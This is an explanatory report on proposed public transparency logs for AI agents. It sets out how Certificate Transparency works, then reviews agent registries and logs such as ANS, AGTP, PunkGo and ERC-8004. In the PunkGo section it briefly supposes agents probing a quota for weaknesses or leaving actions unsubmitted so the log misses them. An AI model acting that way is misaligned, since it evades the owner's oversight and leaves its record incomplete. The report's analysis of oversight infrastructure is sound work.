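# Proposed public transparency logs for AI agent actions and commitments

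## How a public log works, and how Certificate Transparency uses one

A transparency log is a public list to which entries can only be added. Anyone can read it, and its mathematical design lets outsiders detect whether the organisation that runs it, the log operator, has altered or removed an entry. The best-known logs belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for logging website certificates, the small signed files a web server uses to show a browser that it belongs to the domain in the address bar. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject publicly trusted certificates that come without evidence of logging.

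In 2025 and 2026, engineers, companies and researchers proposed similar logs for AI agents. An agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that acts on somebody's behalf, such as by buying things, sending messages or changing files. Some proposals would list agents' identities. Others would record the authority people have given their agents, the commitments agents have made, or their most consequential actions. Most are individual drafts or young projects, and most take Certificate Transparency as their model, so its details matter for judging them.

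### Hashes, trees and proofs

A hash function turns any piece of data, from one word to a whole film, into a short number of fixed length. Certificate Transparency uses one called SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, changing one comma gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint that anyone who holds it can use to check later whether a document has changed.

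A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, fingerprints a list so that anyone can check a single entry without needing all the others, as they would if the whole list were hashed at once. In a log with eight entries, the software hashes each entry separately, which gives eight hashes, A to H. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that A and B give AB, C and D give CD, and so on. It repeats this with the four resulting hashes, then with the remaining two, which leaves a single hash called the root.

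```
                        root
                /                  \
           ABCD                      EFGH
          /    \                    /    \
       AB        CD              EF        GH
      /  \      /  \            /  \      /  \
     A    B    C    D          E    F    G    H
     |    |    |    |          |    |    |    |
     1    2    3    4          5    6    7    8
```

The exact recipe comes from Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, a specification that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet standards, published as RFC 6962. For a list of n entries, with k the largest power of two smaller than n,

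root(n entries) = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ root(first k entries) ‖ root(remaining n − k entries)),

where ‖ means "followed by". A single entry gets the prefix 0x00 instead of 0x01, so that nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry. The rule also settles what happens when the number of entries is not a power of two: with seven entries, four go to the left and three to the right.

The log operator periodically signs a checkpoint, a short statement that gives the number of entries, the time and the root. In Certificate Transparency, this is called a "signed tree head". Anyone who keeps the checkpoint for eight entries has a fingerprint of all eight, in order.

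Suppose a reader has this checkpoint and wants to check whether a document is the sixth entry. The reader hashes the document and gets F. The log supplies the hashes E, GH and ABCD. The reader joins E with F to get EF, joins EF with GH to get EFGH, and joins ABCD with EFGH to get a root. If that root matches the one in the checkpoint, the document is in the log at position six. The three hashes from the log are called an inclusion proof, and the reader does not need to see the other seven entries to use it.

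A consistency proof shows that a log has added entries without changing earlier ones. Suppose a reader kept a checkpoint from when the log held six entries, and its root was the hash of ABCD and EF. The log now has eight entries and supplies ABCD, EF and GH. The reader checks that ABCD and EF hash to the old root, then hashes EF and GH to get EFGH and checks that ABCD and EFGH hash to the new root. Because both calculations use the same ABCD and EF, the first six entries are identical in both versions. If the log operator had rewritten entry two in the meantime, ABCD would have changed, and no three hashes would satisfy both checks.

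These proofs stay small because each doubling of the log adds only one hash. A billion is slightly less than 2 to the power of 30, so an inclusion proof in a log of a billion entries, which may fill terabytes, takes at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. For a consistency proof in a log of n entries, Laurie and colleagues give an upper bound of log₂ n, rounded up, plus one. For the same log, that is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

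### Evidence of tampering, and the difference from a blockchain

A log is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, meaning that tampering can be detected but not prevented. A log operator can delete an entry, recompute the tree and sign a new checkpoint, but it cannot produce a consistency proof between the old checkpoint and the new one. Because it signed both, it cannot disown the evidence. This protection depends on someone having kept an old checkpoint and comparing it with the new one.

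A log operator might still keep two trees, each internally consistent, and show them to different readers. The usual remedy for this split view is a witness, an independent party that countersigns checkpoints. Under the 2013 specification, browsers and other readers were to exchange checkpoints, by a method left to a later document. Its successor, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, still leaves the remedy out of scope and concludes that one has to treat each log as a trusted third party.

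A transparency log has one operator, which alone decides what goes in and in what order. People often take it for a kind of blockchain, and both use hashes to make old entries hard to change. In a blockchain, however, many computers that do not trust one another run a protocol to agree on the next entries, and they reject an entry that breaks the rules, such as a payment that spends the same coin twice. A transparency log has no coin, mining or vote, which makes it cheap to run but also means that two logs of the same kind may hold different entries, and that a single log may hold two entries that contradict each other.

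### From DigiNotar to Certificate Transparency

Browsers trust certificates from any of a long list of organisations called certificate authorities, or issuers. With few exceptions, any issuer can sign a certificate for any domain, so the whole web is about as safe as the weakest issuer on the list.

In July 2011, an intruder in the systems of DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, produced hundreds of false certificates, including one valid for every address under google.com. Somebody then used that certificate to intercept the Gmail traffic of users in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that same month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not tell the public. The break-in became public only at the end of August, when an Iranian user's copy of Chrome rejected the certificate. Chrome caught it because Google had built the expected keys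 for its own sites into the browser, a protection that very few other domains had. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and within weeks it was bankrupt.

For about seven weeks, then, Google had no way to learn that a working certificate for its own name existed. Three Google engineers wrote the 2013 specification for Certificate Transparency, whose logs would let people find out about false certificates issued in their names, though they would not stop an issuer from signing one.

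### The path of one certificate

Suppose a customer orders a certificate for shop.example. The issuer checks that the customer controls the domain, then signs a "precertificate", which has the same content as the final certificate plus a deliberate flaw that makes browsers reject it. The issuer sends this to several logs. Each log checks that the chain of signatures leads back to an issuer it accepts, then returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a dated promise to add the entry within a fixed period, by convention 24 hours. The issuer copies the timestamps into the final certificate and sends it to the customer.

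When a visitor then opens shop.example, the server sends the certificate. The browser checks the issuer's signature and the logs' timestamps, using a list of accepted logs and their keys supplied by the browser maker. It relies on the timestamps as signed promises to log the certificate, without contacting a log or seeing a Merkle proof, because querying a log would delay every connection. Anyone who has seen a timestamp can later check whether the log operator kept the promise by requesting an inclusion proof. If the log cannot supply one, the timestamp is evidence against the operator.

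Meanwhile, the log has added the entry to its tree, where the owner of shop.example, or a service the owner pays, reads it. If the owner did not order the certificate, they can ask the issuer to revoke it or complain to the browser makers, who can stop trusting the issuer altogether. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a false certificate can work for at most the log's permitted delay before it becomes publicly visible. The false Google certificate of 2011 would have been discovered in a day instead of seven weeks if someone at Google had been reading the logs.

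Four roles are at work here.

The submitter is usually the issuer, although anyone may submit a certificate to the log. To keep out spam, the log requires a chain of signatures back to an accepted issuer. It must store the whole chain so that an issuer cannot later avoid responsibility for what it signed.

The enforcer rejects anything that has not gone through a log. In Certificate Transparency, the enforcer is the browser or the operating system.

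The monitor looks through the log for entries that should not be there. Under the 2013 procedure, it also checks the log itself by fetching every new entry, recomputing the tree and comparing the result with the signed root. Specialised "auditors" may check only the log. Google does much of this log checking itself. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a system that checks logs for availability, inclusion and consistency, some of it in near real time, with Chrome security engineers on rotation to deal with the problems it finds.

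The log operator runs the log and signs its checkpoints. A few organisations do this, including Google and the non-profit issuer Let's Encrypt.

The system needs an enforcer because an issuer with something to hide would otherwise leave its certificates out of the log. It also needs monitors to read the log, or a false certificate recorded there would go unnoticed.

### What a log does not check, and why issuers use it anyway

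A log does not verify that an entry is true. Its software checks the chain of signatures and, in some logs, formal points such as the expiry date, but it cannot determine whether the owner of shop.example ordered the certificate. DigiNotar's false Google certificate carried a genuine DigiNotar signature, so a log that recognized DigiNotar as an issuer would have accepted it and returned a valid timestamp. Laurie and colleagues note that a timestamp shows the browser that the domain owner has had a chance to notice a false certificate, but the owner may not have looked.

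Issuers log certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones, an incentive the specification relied on from the start. According to DigiCert, a large commercial issuer, Google required logging in 2015 for "extended validation" certificates, which involve the most thorough identity checks, and in April 2018 for the rest. For years afterwards, DigiCert customers could still opt out, and some did, to keep the names of unannounced products or internal systems private. Google's rules didn't forbid this, but unlogged certificates set off browser warnings, and most DigiCert customers logged everything.

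Google first put a duty on issuers themselves this year. Since 15 June 2026, its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required issuers on Chrome's list to log every precertificate in at least one accepted log before issuing the certificate itself. The policy recommends logging the final certificate too, although DigiCert describes this as mandatory. If an issuer doesn't comply, Google can remove it from Chrome's list, and its certificates then fail for Chrome's users.

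A drawback of public logs is that they reveal every logged domain name. Google does not support any way of hiding names and has no plans to. It explains in *Certificate Transparency*, part of the documentation for the Chromium browser code, that anything that hides names for honest sites would hide them for attackers too. Google also says there that the logs have exposed problems at a large number of issuers, many of which had not known about them.

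### The browsers' rules today

The 2013 specification called for at least one timestamp per certificate, but browsers now require more. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two separate logs if the certificate lasts 180 days or less, and from three if it lasts longer. The logs must come from at least two different operators, and at least one log must still be in good standing when the browser checks. A certificate that doesn't meet these requirements fails to validate. Android applies the same numbers.

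*Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (Wilson, 2021) describes a rule with the same two tiers as Chrome's. Apple counts at most one timestamp from each log operator when a certificate needs two, and at most two when it needs three, so the timestamps must come from at least two operators, as in Chrome. Wilson's stated reason was the risk of letting all the timestamps come from one operator. A single dishonest operator cannot make a secret certificate acceptable if the browser also requires a signature from another operator. Chrome used to require one timestamp from a log that Google ran. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced the switch to two distinct log operators for certificates issued from 15 April 2022.

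The maximum lifetime of a certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 and then, in March 2029, to 47, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of guides to web encryption. Once the limit is 100 days, no new certificate will need three timestamps.

Enforcement can also lapse. Chrome stops checking timestamps if it has gone 70 days without a fresh list of logs, so that an old copy does not reject certificates that rely on logs missing from its list. Firefox has the same limit, as Tong (2026) pointed out in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, which asked whether Apple had one.

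Google and Apple also set rules for log operators. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* provides for testing that a log is append-only and looks the same to everyone, and has new log operators declare that they are independent of existing ones. Apple forbids conflicting views of the tree and requires 99% uptime. Both companies can remove a log from their approved lists at their own discretion, in Google's case "at any time, and for any reason". Browser makers therefore decide which logs count, as well as refusing unlogged certificates.

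RFC 9162 formally replaced the 2013 specification, but neither company's log programme mentions it. Both accept logs that follow either the 2013 specification or a newer design, the static interface, which was developed in response to problems with volume. Aas (2025) reports in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its older logs kept their entries in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each, with annual cloud costs approaching seven figures. Readers who tried to copy a whole log could overload it, and limiting their speed slowed the monitoring that the log was meant to allow.

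A static log publishes the tree as ordinary files, called tiles, of 256 hashes or entries each. Any web cache can serve them, and readers assemble the proofs themselves. Submission works as before, except that the log adds the entry before returning the timestamp, so the timestamp is no longer a promise to add the entry within 24 hours. Chrome and Apple allow such logs a delay of at most one minute. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its older logs permanently on 28 February 2026. For a while, Chrome required one timestamp to come from a log of the older type. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed on behalf of the Chrome team to drop that requirement, and the current policy no longer contains it.

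Browsers may next begin checking Merkle proofs themselves. Every timestamp carries a signature, and signatures that can withstand quantum computers are much larger than today's. An IETF draft on Merkle Tree Certificates would have the server send an inclusion proof instead, making logging part of issuing a certificate. Google (2026) plans a separate list of trusted issuers for quantum-resistant certificates, alongside the current one.

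### Protocols that the agent proposals build on

The proposals for AI agents borrow this machinery and attach it to a few newer standards:

- The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools through it is an MCP server.
- The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different makers find one another and exchange tasks.
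- An agent card is the file in which an A2A agent's provider describes it: its name, its skills, its address and how to log in to it.
- SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, is the IETF's general architecture for logs of signed claims, set out in RFC 9943. An issuer signs a claim about some item, which makes a signed statement. A log service checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which is a proof of logging. An action receipt, a signed record that an agent did something, is a different thing.

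## Four things a public log of AI agents could record

The proposals for AI agents cover at least four kinds of entry, whereas a certificate log holds one. These kinds differ in who signs them and what a reader can conclude from them.

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer with the domain buyer.example runs an AI agent to buy parts and lets it spend up to $50,000 until 31 March. The agent finds a supplier of steel brackets, promises that the manufacturer will buy brackets from nobody else this year, and then pays the supplier $12,000 for a first order. The manufacturer is the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts, and also the agent operator, the organisation that runs it. The supplier is the agent's counterparty.

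| Kind of entry | In the example | Likely signer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | This key belongs to the purchasing agent of buyer.example | The manufacturer, or a registry that vouches for it |
| Grant | The agent may spend up to $50,000 until 31 March | The manufacturer |
| Commitment | The manufacturer will buy brackets from no other supplier this year | The agent or the manufacturer |
| Action | The agent paid the supplier $12,000 | The agent, the software around it, or the supplier |

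The key in the first row is the public half of a key pair. The agent signs messages with the private half, and anyone can check the signatures with the public half.

An entry is genuine if its signature checks out and the log can supply an inclusion proof for it. A genuine entry proves that someone with the signing key signed that exact text, and that the text existed by the time of the checkpoint. The entry may still be false, other entries may be missing, and the conduct it records may have been improper. How much these limits matter depends on the kind of entry.

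### Identities

An identity entry lets the supplier check that an order was signed with the key listed for the manufacturer's purchasing agent. This helps only if the right party signed the entry. If a log accepts statements from anyone, an impostor can list its own key under the manufacturer's name, and the entry will still be genuine in the sense above. Even a correct entry doesn't show whether a thief has since copied the key, whether the manufacturer has replaced the agent's model, or how many other agents buyer.example runs.

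The same model can also run as many instances, each with its own user, memory and tools. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, would give every instance its own identifier, because two instances of one model may behave differently. The identifier could carry further claims, such as which tools the agent can use or how much a human supervises it. They warn that whoever certifies such claims may be incompetent or captured, as with TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking them. They cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, who found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A log of those seals would have shown who issued them and when, but not whether the sites deserved them.

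*Agent Record* (2026) is a draft that applies Certificate Transparency to a separate event log for each agent. It distinguishes identity continuity from history integrity. An identity entry helps only with continuity, which means that the agent using a name today is cryptographically the same party that used it before. History integrity means that nobody has rewritten, reordered or selectively deleted the agent's track record.

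*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) specifies a log for agents' identities and changes in their status. AGTP is a proposed protocol for agent traffic, and its logs would have to accept records of an agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation. The platform that creates the agent signs the entries and runs the log. Hood presents this as a safeguard because an agent without the platform's key cannot forge, alter or omit its own records, but the platform could still omit them.

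### Grants

A grant permits the agent to do something but does not oblige anyone to act. A supplier with the manufacturer's grant can see that a $12,000 payment in February falls within the limit and the dates, but not how much of the $50,000 is left. Four such payments total $48,000, which the grant allows. A fifth brings the total to $60,000, although each payment looks proper by itself. The supplier can detect the excess only if the record includes every payment, a property known as completeness.

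The manufacturer may also have withdrawn the grant, or signed another with a higher limit. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *Agent Auditing Architecture* that auditing has to treat authorisation as changing over time and track those changes across organisations. A valid signature also doesn't show whether the employee who used the manufacturer's key had the right to authorise $50,000, or whether that was a sensible sum to leave to software.

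### Commitments

A commitment restricts what the agent or its principal may do later. If the manufacturer denies the exclusivity deal in June, the supplier can produce the signed promise and show that it was in the log by February. But the grant covers spending and does not mention exclusivity, so the promise may be genuine but unauthorized. Whether it binds the manufacturer is a legal question.

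The entry also does not show whether the agent made the same promise to somebody else, or whether the manufacturer will keep it. No single entry could show that the manufacturer had kept the promise, because exclusivity means not buying elsewhere. A logged payment to another bracket maker would show a breach.

Logging a promise does not enforce it. Chan and colleagues use "commitment device" for a mechanism that enforces a promise, such as a legal contract or money held in escrow. Software can also enforce some promises. For example, one agent can write a blockchain program that pays another agent when a condition is met, and the second agent can inspect the program beforehand. This works less well when the condition concerns the physical world, because the program needs a reliable source of information about it.

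Some designs record a declaration of intent, which resembles a commitment but isn't binding. The agent logs what it is about to do before any software decides whether to allow the action, so that nobody can invent the intention afterwards. Hood treats this as a separate problem and leaves it out of the AGTP log.

### Actions

A grant or commitment takes effect through its signature, so the log holds the actual grant or commitment, as it does with a certificate. An action happens outside the log, and its receipt is only someone's description of it.

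In *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for agent conversation records, one record can contain a session's messages, tool calls, reasoning traces and system events, signed in a form that SCITT logs accept. If the agent signs the receipt for $12,000, the entry proves that the claim of payment was signed with the agent's key, but not that the money arrived. Under Sello, the protocol described in *Notarized Agents* (2026), the receiving party would sign instead. Either way, the entry does not show whether the price was fair, the brackets were delivered, or the agent made other payments that left no receipt.

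### The argument from Certificate Transparency

The argument for public agent logs is that logging made false certificates visible, so it can do the same for false or improper entries about agents. This analogy depends on six premises.

1. The events are discrete. Each identity, grant, commitment or action is a separate item that fits into one entry, as a certificate does.
2. Someone is in a position to submit them. For certificates it is the issuer, which has the file in hand before anyone uses it.
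3. Someone can refuse whatever has not gone through a log, as browsers do, and the refusal costs enough to make logging the better choice.
4. Someone can recognise a wrong entry. The owner of shop.example knows which certificates it ordered, and somebody must know as much about an agent's grants or payments.
5. Publication does little harm. The people concerned must be able to live with whatever an agent log reveals.
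6. Outsiders can keep the log operator honest, by catching one that cheats and no longer relying on its log.

If all six hold, a false grant or a payment over the limit soon becomes visible to someone who can act on it, and agent operators have a reason to log even when they would rather not.

### Who has made the case

Chan and colleagues argue for shared systems outside the agent, which they call agent infrastructure. Most safety research tries to change the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions. Chan and colleagues expect this to fall short, partly because nobody can yet make agents reliably resist manipulation, so firms may want further assurance before they let agents do valuable work. They compare agent infrastructure to the traffic lights and emergency lanes that supplement driver training. It would attribute actions to agents and people, shape how agents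 deal with others, and detect and remedy harm.

Chan and colleagues come closest to Certificate Transparency when they discuss refusing to deal with an agent. They suggest that, just as browsers flag websites that do not use HTTPS (the encrypted form of web traffic), a certification system could warn people and other agents away from agents that lack certain safeguards. Limiting whom an agent can deal with also limits the damage it can do.

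They are more cautious about publication, and their argument does not require a public log of what agents do. They write that an agent can be linked to a legal person without making the link public. A trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it when there is a legal need, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They also warn that leaked activity records could help attackers pick out valuable targets. They leave open whether there should be a registry of certain agent identifiers.

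They see adoption as a common difficulty, since an identifier is of little use until others recognise it. They cite the internet's routing system as a warning. Any network can claim to have a route to any other, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. A verifiable version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes an append-only ledger of agents' transactions and decisions, so that overseers can trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents to the decision that caused it. It does not propose making the ledger public, and it would restrict access to a related store of incident reports to vetted people and designated monitoring systems.

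Hive, a vendor of signed receipts for agents, advertises its log as "Certificate Transparency, but for AI agents". Hive says the log accepts any signed object, from a payment notice to a tool call, without assessing its content, and issues a new signed checkpoint every minute. The company leaves enforcement to whoever checks the receipts, and expects browsers and gateways to start checking them by default.

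### A log on the owner's own machine

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) begins with an AI agent running on someone's home computer, where no provider keeps a log. Zhang, an independent researcher, proposes that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of every action an AI agent takes on their own hardware, and has built a program called PunkGo to provide one.

Only PunkGo's central component, the kernel, can write to the log. When an agent submits an action, the kernel checks whether the agent may act on that target and has enough "energy" left, a quota tied to the machine's computing capacity. If so, the kernel adds the action to a Merkle tree, built using Certificate Transparency's method, and returns a receipt. The owner can require approval for certain actions. If approval is refused, the agent still loses a fifth of the quota set aside for the action, to discourage it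 from probing for weaknesses with endless requests.

The log takes little compute to run. On a desktop PC, Zhang measured about 400 actions a second and a median delay below 1.3 milliseconds. To test tamper detection, Zhang submitted five actions and then altered the third directly in the database. The altered action's hash no longer matched the tree, and its inclusion proof failed.

The log is "complete" only in a narrow sense. In another test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of them aimed at forbidden targets, and the log recorded only the 15 permitted ones. Zhang deliberately left out forbidden attempts, reasoning that the quota already limits probing, but an owner may well want to know about them. The kernel also relies on what agents submit, because it does not carry out actions or confine agents. It would record a $12,000 payment whether or not the money had moved, and it would miss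 any action the agent never submitted.

The owner is the other weak point. Anyone with full control of the machine can stop the kernel, rewrite the database and build a new tree, and Zhang does not claim that the design prevents this attack. Detecting a split view requires a second reader, which a private machine may not have. Zhang proposes publishing the root regularly through an outside service. PunkGo can already export signed checkpoints, but a public service for checking proofs is future work. For now, the log protects an owner against the agent. The supplier in the example would have little reason to rely on a log that the manufacturer could rebuild.

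### What standing the proposals have

Many of the 2026 designs are Internet-Drafts, working documents that people submit to the IETF's public repository. In November 2026, the drafts listed under "a" in the IETF's directory included ones named for an agent identity document, an agent identity system, an agent delegation chain and an approval record. Other designs are research papers or software projects, including Sello and the Agent Name Service, a proposed registry modelled on the internet's domain name system.

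According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, drafts have no formal status, anyone can write one, and the opinions in it are the author's alone. Drafts can still look like IETF standards because they are on the IETF's website. A draft may gain standing when an IETF working group adopts it or when it becomes an RFC. Until then, it expires after six months unless the author submits a new version. Hood's, for example, expires on 27 November 2026. The file name usually shows whether a working group has adopted a draft. Adopted drafts begin with "draft-ietf", while individual ones have the author's surname in place of "ietf", as in "draft-hood-agtp-log".

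The IETF's work on agents was at an early stage in 2026. In *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a January post on the IETF website, a participant giving personal opinions was still asking which parts needed standards. By August there was charter text for a working group, Discovery of Agents With Names, that would standardise how agents find one another. The charter text excludes identity management and most questions of trust. A commenter on the charter noted that month that another group, WIMSE, was partway through adopting a draft on agent identity and authorisation. Participants also circulated a proposed charter for an auditing group called AUDIT. One of the problems it listed was the difficulty of attributing an action to a particular user, agent or delegation.

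Some individual drafts build on documents that the IETF has approved. Hood's log, for example, uses the tree from RFC 9162 and the SCITT receipts from RFC 9943. The IETF's approval of those documents does not extend to drafts that cite them.

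## Public registries of agent identities, agent cards and tool servers

An identity entry links a key to a name, so its usefulness depends on what the name represents and who checked the link. In the Agent Name Service (ANS), the name is an internet domain, and anyone who controls a domain can register agents under it.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) began in 2025 as an Internet-Draft. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) set out the second version in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an individual draft that appeared in April and expired on 15 October 2026. The lead author, Scott Courtney, works at GoDaddy, the domain registrar. On 10 November, the project moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. According to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026), the specification now consists of seven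 documents on topics such as naming, registration, the public log and authentication between agents. The project still describes them as drafts under active development on its home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*.

### One registration, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example hosts its purchasing agent at purchasing.buyer.example. Under the April draft, the manufacturer applies to a registration authority, the organisation that checks applications and arranges the agent's credentials. The application must include a domain, a version number, a display name, at least one address where the agent answers, and a certificate request made with the agent's own key. The manufacturer may add the agent's card and its own Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies companies in financial markets.

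The registration authority first checks that the manufacturer controls the domain, using ACME, the protocol through which Let's Encrypt checks website owners automatically. The authority sets a challenge, and the manufacturer proves control by publishing the correct answer on its web server or in the Domain Name System (DNS). GoDaddy, which runs an ANS registration authority, instead checks the customer's account when the domain is registered with GoDaddy, according to its *Discover Verified AI Agents*.

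The manufacturer then receives two certificates. The server certificate is an ordinary website certificate from a public issuer that covers purchasing.buyer.example and stays the same when the software changes. The identity certificate names one version of the agent, as ans://v1.0.0.purchasing.buyer.example. A private issuer signs it because the rules for publicly trusted website certificates prohibit names of that kind. A supplier has to install the private issuer's root certificate before it can check the identity certificate. When the agent contacts another registered agent, it presents its identity certificate, which shows its domain and version. The manufacturer keeps both private keys, and the registration authority never handles them.

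Next, the registration authority signs a record of the event and sends it to a transparency log, which checks the signature before adding the entry. Courtney and colleagues call this the point of no return. The entry for the purchasing agent would contain:

- its full ANS name, the type of event, and the dates of issue and expiry;
- the authority's identifier for the manufacturer, and its Legal Entity Identifier if it gave one;
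- the fingerprints of both certificates;
- the method the authority used to check the domain, and the agent's DNS records;
- an identifier for the particular installation of the authority's software that handled the application, so that auditors can isolate its entries if someone breaks into it.

If the manufacturer submitted a card, the authority is also supposed to put the card's hash in the entry, although the sample entry in the draft has no field for it. Readers can see an entry only after the log operator has signed a checkpoint that covers it, so they don't have to rely on a promise of later inclusion, unlike browsers that accept timestamps from the older certificate logs.

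The manufacturer also publishes DNS records that the authority has prepared. One gives the agent's protocol and the address of its card, another points to the log entry, and a third holds the fingerprint of the server certificate. The draft is inconsistent about when the manufacturer publishes these records. In its list of steps, the manufacturer publishes them after the authority has sealed the entry. But in its list of registration states, the authority verifies the records before activating an agent on an outside domain, and activation triggers the entry. The order matters because the sample entry lists the DNS records as already in place.

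This part of the design has changed since April. The main ANS records now follow the format of DNS-AID, another Linux Foundation project, and ANS adds one record that points to the log, according to the Linux news site It's FOSS. DNS-AID gives each agent an address record under a predictable name, such as _chatbot._mcp._agents.example.com (Help Net Security, *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS*, 2026), so a client that knows a company's domain can look up its agents without a central directory.

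### New versions and revocation

Any change to the agent's code or configuration requires a new version number, a new identity certificate and a new log entry that refers to the previous one. The domain and server certificate stay the same. Both versions can run at the same time, and the authority sets no deadline for retiring the old one. To undo a bad release, the manufacturer registers the old code again under a higher version number and revokes the faulty version. When the certificate is about to expire but the code is unchanged, the log records a renewal.

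Without special tools, a developer who corrects one line of code would have to generate keys, request a certificate, pass the domain check again and update DNS. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge this burden and propose a software kit that does all of this with one command. The burden matters because developers who find registration tedious will skip it, and the log cannot detect that they have.

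To retire the agent, the manufacturer sends a signed revocation request. The authority invalidates the identity certificate, adds a revocation entry to the log and returns a list of the DNS records to delete. The draft sets a target of under five minutes for the revocation to reach the lists that clients consult. Revocation is permanent, so the manufacturer must register the agent again to bring it back. The authority must also revoke a registration if a different organisation registers an agent at the same domain, because the domain probably has a new owner.

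### Bronze, Silver and Gold checks

A client that connects to a registered agent can check it at three levels. The level depends on which checks the client runs, so two clients may reach different levels with the same agent.

| Level | What the client checks | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate, as a browser would | A public issuer certified this server for this domain |
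| Silver | Also that the certificate's fingerprint matches a signed DNS record | Whoever controls the domain's DNS published this exact certificate |
| Gold | Also that the registration is in the transparency log | A registration authority recorded this agent with this certificate, and nobody has altered the entry |

Bronze does not involve ANS at all. An agent that never registered can pass, as can any web server with a valid certificate.

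Silver protects against a dishonest or hacked certificate issuer. DigiNotar's false Google certificate would have failed this check, since its fingerprint would not have matched one that Google had published. The method, DANE, works only if the domain uses DNSSEC, which signs DNS records. Without those signatures, the client must ignore the fingerprint and gets only Bronze protection. The registration authority warns applicants whose domains lack DNSSEC but registers them anyway.

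For Gold, the client follows the DNS pointer to the log entry and checks the inclusion proof and the signature on the checkpoint. It also compares the server's certificate with the fingerprint in the entry and confirms that the agent's latest recorded status is still active. If the log doesn't respond, the client falls back to Silver and records the downgrade.

The draft also allows a quicker form of Gold, in which the agent attaches a proof of logging to its card and the client checks it without contacting the log. However, an old proof remains valid after the authority has revoked the agent, because revocation adds a new entry without removing the old one. The client would have to learn of the revocation some other way, such as from the issuer's revocation list.

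None of the levels covers the agent's conduct. Courtney and colleagues write that the registration authority answers only the question "Who are you?" They leave it to outside auditors to assess the agent's governance and to reputation services to score its conduct, based on transactions and disputes.

### What GoDaddy runs, and what its promoters claim

GoDaddy operates the registration authority, a searchable registry and a public log. Each agent's page shows its owner, version, certificate fingerprints, DNS records and a summary of its inclusion proof. Neither GoDaddy nor the project's home page gives the number of registered agents, so it is hard to tell how widely the system is used. It's FOSS reports one early deployment, in the agent directory of AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project. Eleven organisations support ANS, including Cloudflare, Salesforce and DigiCert, though they may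 not use it.

Some of the publicity claims much more than the design provides. GoDaddy describes its log as a "complete, tamper-proof record" of agents' lifecycle events and, on the same page, as tamper-evident. Only "tamper-evident" is accurate, and the record is complete only if every agent operator registers every change. GoDaddy also promises there "No more uncertainty about who operates an agent or what it actually does." When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its plans for ANS in June, it said that users could verify an agent's permissions and whether its code had changed. The April draft provides for neither, and the project's home page makes a more modest claim: "ANS establishes identity. Applications still decide what a peer may do."

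### Registries without a transparency log

The official MCP Registry, which the MCP project launched as a preview in September 2025, lists MCP servers. A listing gives the server's name, its version, and either the software package to download or the web address of a hosted server. Publishers must prove they control the name. A name that begins with io.github requires a login to the matching GitHub account, and a name based on a domain requires proof through DNS or the domain's website.

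Publishers cannot edit a published version and must issue a new one instead. The registry's software enforces this rule, but the registry publishes no Merkle tree or signed checkpoints. If its maintainers or an intruder changed an old listing, a reader with a saved copy would see the difference but could not prove which copy was genuine.

Agent cards in the A2A protocol can carry a signature. The provider puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order do not affect the signature, and signs the result. A client that has the provider's public key can detect any alteration to the signed card. Signing is optional, and the client has to obtain the right key reliably. A client also cannot learn about earlier cards from the signature. A provider can replace its card every hour, or give different cards to different clients, and each one will have a valid signature.

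ERC-8004 (*Trustless Agents*), published in August 2025 by Marco De Rossi, Davide Crapis, Jordan Ellis and Erik Reppel, proposes agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain. Its identity registry issues each agent a token with a number and a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists its addresses. Separate registries hold feedback from clients and the results of outside checks. Because the tokens are on a blockchain, anyone can see who registered an agent and when, and each time the owner changed the link.

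The registration file is usually stored off the blockchain, which holds a link to it. If the link is an ordinary web address, the owner can rewrite the file without leaving a trace on the blockchain. If the link contains the file's hash, as links in the IPFS file-sharing system do, any change to the file requires a new link, which the blockchain records.

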